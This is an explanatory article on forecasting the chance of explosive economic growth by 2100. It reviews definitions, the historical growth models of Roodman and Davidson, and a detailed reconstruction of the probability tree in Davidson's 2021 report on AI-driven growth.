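# Forecasting the probability of explosive economic growth by 2100 from conditional estimates

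## What explosive growth means and how its probability can be split into parts

Explosive growth is a hypothetical speed-up in which the world economy would grow by about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times faster than now. The world economy has never come near such a rate. Some researchers take the idea seriously mainly because of artificial intelligence. An economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and educate people, so if machines could do nearly all the work people do, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output. Others expect growth to stay near its present pace, or to slow as population growth fades.

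Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, studied the question to decide how much weight to give to risks from advanced AI. In a draft report, its researcher Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at about 80 percent. The term means AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and Cotra took this to mean that the economy would grow 20 to 30 percent a year. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100, those grounds would also rule out transformative AI this century. Cotra's colleague Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found no grounds strong enough and judged explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

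Estimating the probability of explosive growth requires a definition that someone in 2100 could check against the statistics. It also helps to split the question into smaller ones, because experts on AI usually aren't experts on economic growth.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product, or GWP, is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. Economists also call it world GDP. It equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, as Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, explains in a shorter companion piece. Growth per person leaves out the part that comes from having more people. The exact relation is:

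(1 + GWP growth) = (1 + population growth) × (1 + growth per person)

When population grows by 1 percent and income per person by 2 percent, GWP grows by about 3 percent. Population growth makes little difference when growth is explosive. If population still grows by 1 percent but income per person grows by 30 percent, GWP grows by 31.3 percent. All these rates are "real", meaning adjusted for inflation. They also include improvements in quality, so an economy can become ten times as large without containing ten times as many cars.

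Growth is exponential when the percentage stays the same from year to year. To find how long such an economy takes to double, solve (1 + g)^T = 2 for the number of years T, where g is the annual growth rate:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 3 percent growth a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years. At 15 percent it doubles in 5 years, and at 30 percent it doubles in 2.6 years. The 3 percent baseline is still about right, since the International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

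At 30 percent annual growth, the world economy would become almost fourteen times as large in ten years. At 3 percent, the same increase takes 89 years. Davidson illustrates this pace by imagining past changes happening ten times as fast. Electrification in Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. That change would have taken four years. Some fields, such as fundamental physics, might go no faster than today, as long as other sectors made up the difference.

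Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. An economy of size 1 that starts out growing at 3 percent a year would grow at 6 percent once it had doubled, and at 30 percent once it was ten times its original size. In continuous form, dY/dt = 0.03 × Y², where Y is output. This economy reaches a 30 percent growth rate after 30 years and infinite size a little over three years later. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must stop describing the economy at some point.

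Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in their review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, that some theoretical work reserves the word "explosive" for this kind of runaway growth. Forecasters mostly use it to mean a high growth rate. By their definition, an economy whose growth jumped to 30 percent a year and stayed there would count as explosive, even though it would be growing exponentially. Growth would still have to speed up for a period to get from 3 percent to 30 percent.

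### Five thresholds

Davidson's headline definition of explosive growth is GWP growth of more than 30 percent a year, occurring by 2100. The probability in Appendix G of the same work is for a narrower event, in which output *per person* grows by more than 30 percent a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. A boom from 2098 to 2110 would qualify, but one from 2050 to 2058 would be too short.

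Cotra's threshold is lower, and it applies to the AI rather than to the economy. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a podcast interview, Cotra put growth at roughly 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1 percent after it. The threshold is a second tenfold rise, from today's 2 to 3 percent a year to 20 to 30 percent. The AI only has to be able to cause that growth if its makers sold it in a free market and people used it wherever it was profitable. If the makers kept it for military advantage, transformative AI would exist, but the growth might never appear in the statistics.

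The Forecasting Research Institute set a still lower bar in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 forecasters. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-run questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the tournament's question as whether global real GDP in some year by 2100 will exceed 115 percent of the highest figure in any full earlier year. A survey after the tournament used the same rule to define transformative AI, which is a little odd because growth of more than 15 percent from another source, such as cheap fusion power, would also meet it.

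Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, study growth "an order of magnitude" faster than is typical in today's frontier economies, meaning the richest and most technologically advanced ones. That phrase could describe 20 percent growth as easily as 30, but they set an exact threshold, which is that real gross world product in a year must exceed 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), uses the same rule. Erdil and Besiroglu also require statistical agencies to work at least as well as they now do in rich countries, which includes counting new kinds of product and sampling often enough. This could matter a good deal at 30 percent growth, because an agency that kept pricing last year's products would miss much of what was new.

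Three hypothetical histories show the differences. In the first, GWP falls by a quarter in a disaster and recovers to its old level a year later. In the second, GWP rises 16 percent above its previous record in a single year, then returns to normal growth. In the third, GWP grows by slightly more than 30 percent a year for eight years.

| Definition | Rebound after a slump | One year at 16 percent | Eight years at 30 percent |
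|---|---|---|---|
| GWP growth above 30 percent a year | Yes, if read literally | No | Yes |
| Growth per person above 30 percent a year for over ten years, beginning before 2100 | No | No | No |
| AI capable of causing 20 to 30 percent growth | No | Growth figures cannot settle it | Yes, if AI is the cause |
| GWP above 115 percent of its earlier peak | No | Yes | Yes |
| GWP above 130 percent of its earlier peak | No | No | Yes |

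The rebound passes the headline test because an economy that loses a fraction d of its output has to grow by d / (1 − d) to recover. If GWP drops from 100 to 75, the return to 100 is growth of 33 percent, and any fall of more than 23 percent followed by a full one-year recovery would also pass. Erdil and Besiroglu worded their definition to exclude such recoveries, which nobody would call explosive growth. Under their definition, GWP starting from 75 would have to rise by more than 73 percent in a year to pass 130.

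Nothing in recent history comes close to this case. The 2020 recession was the deepest since the Second World War, and world output per person shrank by nearly 4 percent, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026). The rebound the following year was the largest in the first year after any of the five global recessions since 1960. Undoing a 4 percent fall takes growth of only 4.2 percent. So the clause about earlier peaks is meant for catastrophes, which a forecast to 2100 has to allow for.

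Eight years of 30 percent growth is a more awkward case. World output would multiply by eight, and most people who lived through it would presumably say that growth had exploded. But it falls short of the ten years required in Davidson's appendix. It also misses the next category down, growth per person above 5 percent for more than twenty years, if every one of those years has to exceed 5 percent. If population is flat and growth is 2 percent in all the other years, the average from 2021 to 2100 is about 4.5 percent, which counts as ordinary exponential growth. Davidson surely did not intend that, and a burst that short may be unlikely anyway, but the example shows how much the classification depends on the required duration.

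Any year in which GWP passes 130 percent of its old peak also meets the 115 percent rule, so a consistent forecaster can't give the 130 percent rule a higher probability than the 115 percent rule. More than ten years of 30 percent growth per person would satisfy both rules unless population were collapsing, so it should get the lowest probability of the three. Someone who gives the tournament question a very low probability should therefore give 30 percent growth a very low one too, but a high probability on the tournament question is compatible with either a high or a low probability of 30 percent growth. Cotra's standard isn't part of this ordering, because AI could meet it without any change in measured growth.

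From here on, "explosive growth" means GWP growth of more than 30 percent a year, excluding rebounds, unless a source sets a different threshold.

### Splitting the probability

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. A joint probability is the chance that two events both happen. Multiplication leads from one to the other:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

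Let A be the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do at no greater cost, and let B be explosive growth. Someone might think B very likely given A and still think it unlikely that both will happen, because they doubt that A will happen.

The overall and conditional probabilities are easy to confuse, since "the chance of explosive growth from AI" could describe either. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gives explosive growth this century a 30 percent probability *conditional* on sufficiently advanced AI. In Davidson's appendix, however, 30 percent is the overall probability, and the conditional one is about 60 percent. A reader who took the 30 percent as conditional and multiplied it by the probability of getting such AI would lower the forecast twice for the same uncertainty.

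The overall probability needs one more piece, because growth might explode without human-level AI. Adding up both routes gives:

P(explosive) = p × q + (1 − p) × r

The arrival link, p, is the probability that human-level AI comes early enough for explosive growth to begin by 2100. The growth link, q, is the probability of explosive growth if human-level AI does come in time, and r is the probability of explosive growth if it does not. Davidson mentions brain emulation (running human minds on computers) and radical biotechnology as ways growth could become explosive without human-level AI. He also includes causes that nobody can yet imagine, just as an economist in 1600 could hardly have imagined the Industrial Revolution.

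To count toward p, the AI must arrive "in time", which means enough years before 2100 for growth to build up. If the build-up took fifteen years, AI that arrived in 2090 would be too late, and that case would count toward 1 − p, as would cases in which the AI never arrives.

Take some invented numbers: p = 0.6, q = 0.5 and r = 0.05. Out of 100 imagined centuries, 60 get human-level AI in time, and growth explodes in 30 of those. The other 40 do not get it in time, and growth explodes anyway in 2. The total is 32 out of 100:

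0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32

In this example, the conditional probability is 50 percent, the joint probability is 30 percent and the overall probability is 32 percent. The last term adds little here, and forecasters sometimes drop it. In the companion piece, Davidson multiplies only an arrival link of over 30 percent by a growth link of over a third to get "at least 10%" for AI-driven explosive growth. Since r cannot be negative, this kind of product is also a lower bound on the probability of explosive growth from any cause.

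The identity is true whatever the numbers are, but p and q must refer to the same kind of AI. A more demanding definition of human-level AI makes its arrival less likely and explosive growth more likely once it has arrived. If p comes from a survey about AI that can do any desk job, and q from an economic model in which machines replace all labour, their product is not the probability of any well-defined event.

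This problem is worse for transformative AI in Cotra's sense, which by definition *could* drive growth of 20 to 30 percent. That definition already includes most of the growth link, leaving only the questions of whether people would use the AI that way and whether growth would exceed 30 percent rather than stop at 20. Multiplying a forecast for this kind of AI by a full growth link would therefore count doubts about bottlenecks twice.

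Forecasters can also count regulation twice. Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as one of the more serious obstacles to explosive growth. But governments strict enough to keep AI out of most of the economy might also slow its development, and 1 − p already includes some of the cases in which they do. The growth link should therefore count only the regulation a forecaster would expect if human-level AI had been built, which could be looser than they would expect without that information.

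## What past growth alone predicts for 2100

Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. If that trend continues, the world in 2100 will be a little over four times as rich per person as it is today, with no explosion. But the growth rate of total world output has risen from a few hundredths of a percent a year in ancient times to about 3 percent, and extending that curve predicts explosive growth within decades. The forecasts differ because the first uses 120 years of data and the second uses 12,000. Neither uses any estimate of progress in AI.

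### The record since 1900

The United States usually stands in for the economic frontier. Its output per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since 1870, and Davidson counts the Great Depression as the only real exception to the trend. Growth has been less steady in England and western Europe, and American growth has slowed somewhat since 2000.

Most of the projections to 2100 that he found come from models with a simple core:

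Y = A × K^α × L^β

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents set how much an extra machine or worker adds to output. The modeller takes L from United Nations population projections and lets A grow at its average rate since 1900. Capital builds up through saving, but each new machine adds less than the last unless workers or technology keep pace. In the long run, growth in output per person therefore depends on the growth rate the modeller chose for A. These models typically give growth in output per person of 1 to 3 percent a year.

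Statistical forecasts work directly from the growth figures. Müller, Stock and Watson built one in 2019 from the incomes of many countries, with the rich countries setting the pace that the others approach. At its centre is the equation

g_t = μ + u_t

where g_t is growth per person in year t, μ is a constant and u_t is a disturbance that averages zero over the long run. Growth can stay above or below μ for years, but it always comes back. Explosive growth would require an enormous μ that u_t had, by coincidence, cancelled out for the whole of the last century. Even if the data showed growth plainly speeding up, a model of this form would still report a constant long-run average. Its tiny probability of explosive growth is a consequence of the equation, so it can't count as separate evidence against an explosion.

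*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016) forecasts average American growth over 10 to 75 years using a looser model, which lets the average itself drift. But it assumes that changes in growth follow the same statistical pattern over time, and under accelerating growth those changes would get larger as the economy expanded.

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) surveyed experts from several fields, all nominated by their peers. Each expert gave a median and four other percentiles for average annual growth in world output per person up to 2100. The team averaged the answers at each percentile, after dropping the extreme answers, and fitted a normal distribution. Its mean is 2.06 percent a year and its standard deviation is 1.12 percentage points, a wider spread than earlier forecasts implied.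 No expert's 90th percentile was above 6 percent.

However, an average over ninety years can hide explosive growth that starts late. If output per person grew by 2 percent a year from 2010 to 2090 and then by 30 percent a year for a decade, the average would be 4.8 percent, which is below the 6 percent ceiling. The fitted distribution still gives less than a 1 percent chance of an average that high, but this figure comes from the tail of a curve fitted to answers between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and nobody asked the experts about outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely.

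Davidson also cautions that the participants saw growth data for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration or advanced AI. They rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. Their answers are good evidence that growth specialists didn't expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they had considered the possibility and rejected it.

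### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

World output grew by more than 0.03 percent a year for the first time around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3 percent around 1400 and by more than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took over six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to this whole history. Without its random element, the equation is

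growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ

If the exponent B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and if B is negative, the growth rate falls. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of world output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, an increase of about 46 percent. The constant s is about 0.00015 when Y is in billions of dollars, and δ is a small negative number that matters only for ancient economies. For 10,000 BCE, with output of $1.6 billion, the formula gives growth of 0.016 percent a year. For output of $70,000 billion, roughly the 2019 level, it gives 7 percent.

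When δ is negligible, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 / (B × g), where g is the current growth rate. At 7 percent growth, this is 1 / (0.55 × 0.07), or 26 years. The full model adds random shocks that permanently shift the path of history, such as an epidemic that might delay an invention by centuries. The model's median year for infinite output is 2047. Its median for the first year of growth above 30 percent is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

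Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. Output might rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed some resource it depended on. The economist Robert Solow fairly complained about models in which a quantity will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas", but a model that fails at the extreme can still be accurate before that point, as Newton's mechanics is at ordinary speeds.

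Roodman also questions whether steady growth is plausible. Standard growth models produce it only because the modeller assumes that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a steady rate regardless of output. If every input responds to output, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. So the theory behind the 2 percent trend is weaker than the trend's long record suggests.

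### The demographic transition

The acceleration depended on a growing population as well as on machines and ideas. For most of history, more output meant more food and a larger population, and a larger population had more new ideas, which raised output again. Technology makes this loop powerful because any number of farmers can use the same better plough design. Doubling workers and machines roughly doubles output, and improving technology as well more than doubles it.

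In rich countries the loop broke around 1880. Incomes kept rising, but families had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Since then, extra output has gone into making people richer and better educated. The fall in births later spread to most of the world, where the average number of births per woman dropped from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Because of this fall, an early forecast of the same type as Roodman's failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year by 2019.

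The economic data fit this explanation fairly well. When Roodman applied his model to French output per person, every figure after 1870 was below the model's median prediction. The run of low figures came later for the world as a whole, where birth rates also fell later. World output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 was always between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier data. Each miss is small, but four in a row in the same direction look more like a change in how the economy works than like chance.

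A rival explanation is that new ideas have become harder to find, but both explanations may contribute. In the models that *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* treats as most plausible, each advance takes more research effort than the last, so population must grow just to keep growth constant. We would then expect flat growth since 1880. Davidson checked several growth models and found that if population had kept responding to output, growth would have kept accelerating even as ideas got harder to find. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century.

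If that is right, economic growth should slow this century, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow. The long acceleration would resume only if something else took the place of population growth, which is why AI workers matter to the argument.

### Starting from today's growth rate

Roodman's model also starts from too high a growth rate. Its median for 2020 was about 7 percent, twice the actual rate of recent decades. In the model, the shocks of one period are unrelated to those of the next, so it predicts an immediate return to the old curve after fifty slow years. Actual growth is serially correlated, meaning that a slow period makes another slow one more likely. Under the simple formula, growth of 3.5 percent instead of 7 doubles the time left until infinite output, from 26 years to 52.

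Davidson built a "growth multiplier" model to correct for this. It works as follows:

1. Divide history into periods in which world output grew by a fixed factor r, and calculate the average growth rate in each.
2. Divide each period's growth rate by that of the period before, and list the results. These are the growth multipliers. Growth from 2000 to 2019, for instance, was 1.19 times as fast as from 1977 to 2000.
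3. Draw a multiplier at random, with older ones less likely to come up, and multiply the current growth rate by it.
4. Calculate how long output takes to grow by the factor r at the new rate, which is ln r / ln(1 + g), and move the calendar forward by that many years.
5. Add the drawn multiplier to the list and return to step 3.

Suppose that r is 2, that growth is 3 percent in 2025 and that the list contains only 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. One invented run might go like this:

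| Period begins | World output (2025 = 1) | Multiplier drawn | New growth rate | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5% | 15.7 |
| 2041 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.6% | 19.6 |
| 2060 | 4 | 2 | 7.2% | 10.0 |
| 2070 | 8 | 2 | 14.4% | 5.2 |
| 2075 | 16 | 1.5 | 21.6% | 3.5 |
| 2079 | 32 | 1.5 | 32.4% | 2.5 |

In this run, explosive growth begins in 2079. If the first three draws had all been 0.8, output would have doubled only twice by 2091 and growth would have fallen to about 1.5 percent. Many such runs together give a probability for each date.

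With his preferred settings, Davidson gets a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036, 50 percent by 2093 and 70 percent by 2200. In about 15 percent of cases it never happens. Step 5 makes a run of low draws more likely to continue. Without it, the chance that explosive growth never happens drops to about zero, while the median moves only from 2093 to 2090.

Serial correlation alone delays the median year of explosive growth by 30 to 50 years compared with Roodman's. Discounting old data delays it further. A discount rate of 0.9 means an observation loses a tenth of its weight for each halving of the economy's size as we go back in time. The table gives the median year for several discount rates and two values of r, along with the weight of old observations relative to one from 2000.

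| Discount rate | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Median, r = 2 | Median, r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100% | 100% | 2071 | 2084 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 49% | 2072 | 2088 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 23% | 2075 | 2093 |
| 0.85 | 38% | 10% | 2081 | 2105 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% | 2090 | 2130 |

Davidson prefers a discount rate of 0.9 with r at 1.6, and considers rates of 0.8 or lower unreasonable for such a long forecast. But lowering the rate from 0.9 to 0.85 is enough to push the median date past 2100, and it would be hard to show that one of these rates is right and the other wrong. He considers Roodman's model too aggressive and his own too conservative in one respect, because a single slow period permanently holds growth down. Neither model corrects for the demographic transition, so even the later dates depend on the assumption that the past acceleration can continue.

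### A smooth rise or a few steps

In both models, growth accelerates throughout history. But growth might have been slow and roughly constant for thousands of years, then risen to a faster constant rate between about 1500 and 1900. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed a gradual transition like this. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was a single event, and the apparent long acceleration comes from fitting a smooth curve through it.

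The evidence on whether growth accelerated smoothly is mixed. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of Roodman's predictions, so growth rose faster around the Industrial Revolution than a smooth acceleration would imply. French output per person also shows something like a step around 1800.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found evidence for the smooth view by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another for about ten thousand years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not fully explain the match.

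The dispute is hard to settle because nobody measured world output in antiquity. Davidson accepts that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. When he fitted Roodman's equation only to data from before 1600, he estimated B at 0.18 with a series starting in 10,000 BCE and at 0.50 with one starting in 5000 BCE. An estimate this sensitive to the starting date is weak evidence about the shape of ancient growth. Going back further makes matters worse, because the model fitted to a million years of data gives a 98 percent chance that civilisation eventually collapses.

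The forecasts themselves are less sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. Roodman pushed all his data points to the top and then to the bottom of their plausible ranges, and the median date moved by less than five years. Growth was certainly much slower in the past than it is now, and that is enough to produce an accelerating curve. Dropping the old data altogether has a much larger effect, as the median dates for explosive growth show:

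| First year of data | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Roodman's model fits poorly when the data begin in 1300 or later, so its last three dates are unreliable. When fitted to data from 1950 onwards, equations of this family typically show growth slowing and output levelling off.

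A past step up in growth doesn't rule out another. The economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential growth phases, with farming and industry each starting a faster one. He used the pattern of earlier transitions to tentatively project another by 2100, after which the world economy would double every two weeks or less. Two or three transitions are very few to infer a pattern from, and Davidson advises treating the timing as highly uncertain.

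### If none of the models is reliable

Someone who distrusts all these models has no explanation for why growth rose in the past or why it has been steady since. Davidson calls this the ignorance story. It gives no reason to expect explosive growth, but ruling it out would mean rejecting every theory that makes it plausible. The lack of precedent for 30 percent growth isn't enough to rule it out either. In 1750 growth had never been above about 0.3 percent a year, so the same reasoning would have ruled out today's 3 percent.

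If we don't know what causes a step up in growth, our estimate of the chance of another by 2100 depends on whether we count past steps per year or per doubling of output. Suppose the Industrial Revolution was the only step since 10,000 BCE. One step in 12,000 years suggests a chance of about 0.6 percent of another by 2100. But world output doubled about fifteen times over that period, and at 3 percent growth it would double about three more times by 2100. One step in fifteen doublings suggests a chance of nearly 20 percent. Counting doublings seems more sensible if change depends on how much people produce and invent rather than on the passage of years, but a single past step can't confirm that. The chance of explosive growth would be lower than either figure, since a new step might raise growth to only 6 or 10 percent.

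A sceptic of every model might reasonably use growth data alone to put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 anywhere from under 1 percent to somewhat below 20 percent. For the next decade or two, the recent record deserves most of the weight because it is better measured and closer to present conditions. It deserves less weight over 75 years because those conditions could change in that time.

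## Davidson's 2021 estimate, step by step

Growth data alone might lead someone who distrusts every model to a probability anywhere from under 1 percent to somewhat below 20 percent. Davidson's central estimate is higher, at about 30 percent, and nearly all of it depends on AI. He explains it in Appendix G of his report with a probability tree, which is a branching set of questions with a probability at each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that events follow that path. Adding up the paths that end in explosive growth gives the total:

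0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.281

Here 0.45 is the arrival link, 0.60 is the growth link, and 0.02 is the chance of explosive growth if the AI does not arrive in time. The event is the strict one described earlier, which requires more than ten years of explosive growth per person. Davidson offers the method as a rough guide that relies on "vague concepts and difficult judgement calls", and warns that others may not find it useful.

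### A virtual worker by 2080

Davidson builds the tree around imaginary "AI robots", each of which can replace one human worker and do the job more cheaply. He chose them because they are easy to put into economic models. But to forecast when AI will be good enough, he uses a different milestone, the "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. He believes a virtual worker would probably lead quickly to the robotics that explosive growth requires.

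The tree has no separate branch for that "probably", so the calculation includes the move from virtual workers to robots as if that step were certain. Davidson accounts for some of the doubt in the arrival link, where the need for human-level robotics is one of his reasons for choosing a lower figure than his colleague Cotra.

The virtual worker has to exist by 2080. In the growth models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30 percent even with AI robots, so he allows two decades, although he suspects that a few years would be enough. For the probability of meeting this deadline, he takes a weighted average of three forecasts:

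| Basis of the forecast | Probability by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate of when enough computing power becomes affordable | 50% | 0.70 | 35.0 points |
| A survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 | 6.75 points |
| Analogies with earlier technological developments | 15% | 0.15 | 2.25 points |
| Total | | 1.00 | 44 points |

Davidson rounds the result to 45 percent. Cotra's best guess was 70 percent and her low-end figure was 40, so the 50 percent in the table is his adjustment. Apart from robotics, he gives less weight than she does to some of the quicker routes to advanced AI. The survey figure is the average of about 60 and 30 percent, because researchers gave very different answers to two similar questions about machines replacing people.

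Davidson doesn't explain the weights, though they affect the result a good deal. Four fifths of the total comes from Cotra's framework, so the arrival link is largely her forecast, adjusted downward.

### If the virtual worker arrives

The growth link begins with the question of whether AI robots would tend to make growth explode if nothing unexpected got in the way. Davidson reaches his answer, 80 percent, in three steps:

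1. He puts about 80 percent on theories in which growth in income ultimately comes from new ideas. With realistic numbers, these theories predict that AI robots would make growth explode.
2. He raises this to 90 percent because several rival theories, in which growth comes from accumulating machines or skills, predict the same thing.
3. He cuts it back to 80 percent because the models might fail in an economy where machines can replace workers completely.

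Davidson assigns most of the remaining 20 percent to the possibility that no current theory describes the world well, rather than to a particular alternative theory.

He then allows a 25 percent chance that an unanticipated bottleneck keeps growth below 30 percent. Bottlenecks could include regulation, the time that physical experiments take, and the extraction of raw materials. But governments and firms would have huge incentives to remove any obstacle, and success in a single country might be enough for explosive growth.

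This is one of the least supported numbers in the tree. Davidson did "very little research" on the question, and in the main text he says only that the probability is below 50 percent.

The growth link is therefore 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. Davidson thinks this may be too low, because he would have said about 75 percent if he had judged the link without splitting it into steps. With 75 percent, the overall estimate would be 35 percent.

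Double counting could explain part of the gap. The multiplication is correct if 25 percent is the chance of a bottleneck when the growth models are otherwise sound. But the models could also fail by leaving out an important bottleneck, and a forecaster could easily deduct for that at both steps.

The tree also covers cases in which AI arrives but growth does not explode. If a bottleneck appears, Davidson gives an 80 percent chance that growth passes 5 percent a year first. Large countries have grown much faster than that. China's output, for example, grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018. But the same bottleneck might already be holding back the richest economies, so he gives a 20 percent chance that growth stops short of 5 percent. He calls this split somewhat arbitrary.

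If AI has no tendency to make growth explode, Davidson thinks steady growth and slowing growth are equally likely. He would think slowing growth more likely without advanced AI, but advanced AI might at least maintain the present rate.

### If it does not arrive

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth without the virtual worker at 2 percent. The estimate is low because he favours theories in which past acceleration came from a growing number of minds, and few technologies other than AI could restart that process. He considers it less stable than his other estimates and thinks 5 to 10 percent would also be reasonable.

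Otherwise growth either slows or stays roughly steady. Davidson starts with the 75 percent weight he gives to theories in which ideas get harder to find, so that growth slows along with population. He subtracts 10 points because AI might raise growth somewhat even if it cannot replace workers in general. That leaves 65 percent for slowing growth and 35 percent for steady growth.

### Adding up the branches

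Multiplying along each path gives the following probabilities:

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker, tendency to explode, no bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
| Virtual worker, tendency to explode, bottleneck above 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 7.2% | 5 to 30% growth |
| Virtual worker, tendency to explode, bottleneck below 5% growth | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 1.8% | Unclear, probably steady |
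| Virtual worker, no tendency to explode, growth holds up | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Steady |
| Virtual worker, no tendency to explode, growth slows | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Slowing |
| No virtual worker, growth explodes anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No virtual worker, growth holds up | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Steady |
| No virtual worker, growth slows | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Slowing |

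The totals are close to the figures that Davidson reports. All the growth rates are per person.

| Outcome | Sum of the paths | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 28.1% | about 30% |
| No explosion, but above 5% a year for more than twenty years | 7.2% | about 8% |
| Steady growth, averaging 1.5 to 5% a year | 25.2% | about 25% |
| Slowing growth, averaging below 1.5% a year | 39.5% | about 40% |

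Davidson's figures add up to 103 percent because he rounds to one significant digit or to the nearest 5. That rounding doesn't explain the 8 percent, since four fifths of the 9 percent chance of a bottleneck is 7.2, which rounds to 7. He may have rounded the 9 up to 10 first, which would give exactly 8, but he doesn't say, and the difference is too small to matter.

In his written explanation, he also doesn't specify what happens when a bottleneck stops growth below 5 percent. In the table, this path counts as steady growth. Counting it as slowing growth instead would change the two totals to 23.4 and 41.3 percent, which still round to 25 and 40 to the nearest 5.

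More strangely, the estimate includes no path to growth of between 5 and 30 percent without the virtual worker. Growth either explodes, with a probability of 2 percent, or stays in the ordinary range. It is hard to see why growth could jump to 30 percent in that case but not rise to 8 percent. The omission has little effect on the chance of explosive growth, but it probably makes the estimated chance of 5 to 30 percent growth too low.

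Slowing growth is the most likely single outcome, although the report became known for the possibility of explosive growth. The forecast depends heavily on whether a virtual worker arrives. If it does, explosive growth has a 60 percent chance and slowing growth a 10 percent chance. If it doesn't, slowing growth has about a 64 percent chance. Paths with a virtual worker contribute 27 of the 28.1 percentage points for explosive growth.

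### The floor of 10 percent

The 10 percent in Davidson's main text is a lower bound, the product of minimum values for the two links (over 30 percent and over a third). His central figures for those links are 45 and 60 percent, which multiply to 27 percent. The companion piece also gives a lower bound of 25 percent for a future in which the world economy takes about 50 years to double, growing about 1.4 percent a year. His central figure for slowing growth, defined a little differently, is 40 percent.

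Davidson's "at least 10%" is a lower bound on his probability of explosive growth, not his best estimate. A forum post about his report quoted it as a sign that he was more sceptical than most people at Open Philanthropy. The quoted passage also contained Cotra's 80 percent, but that figure is for human-level AI arriving by 2100. The closest comparison is between their estimates for its arrival by 2080, which are 45 percent for Davidson and 70 percent for Cotra. He was more sceptical than Cotra, but by much less than the gap between 10 and 80 percent suggests.

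Davidson writes that on another day his probability of explosive growth might be as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. He is more confident that explosive, steady and slowing growth each deserve a probability above 10 percent. If he changed only his forecast of when AI will arrive, he would have to be certain of a virtual worker by 2080 to reach 60 percent.

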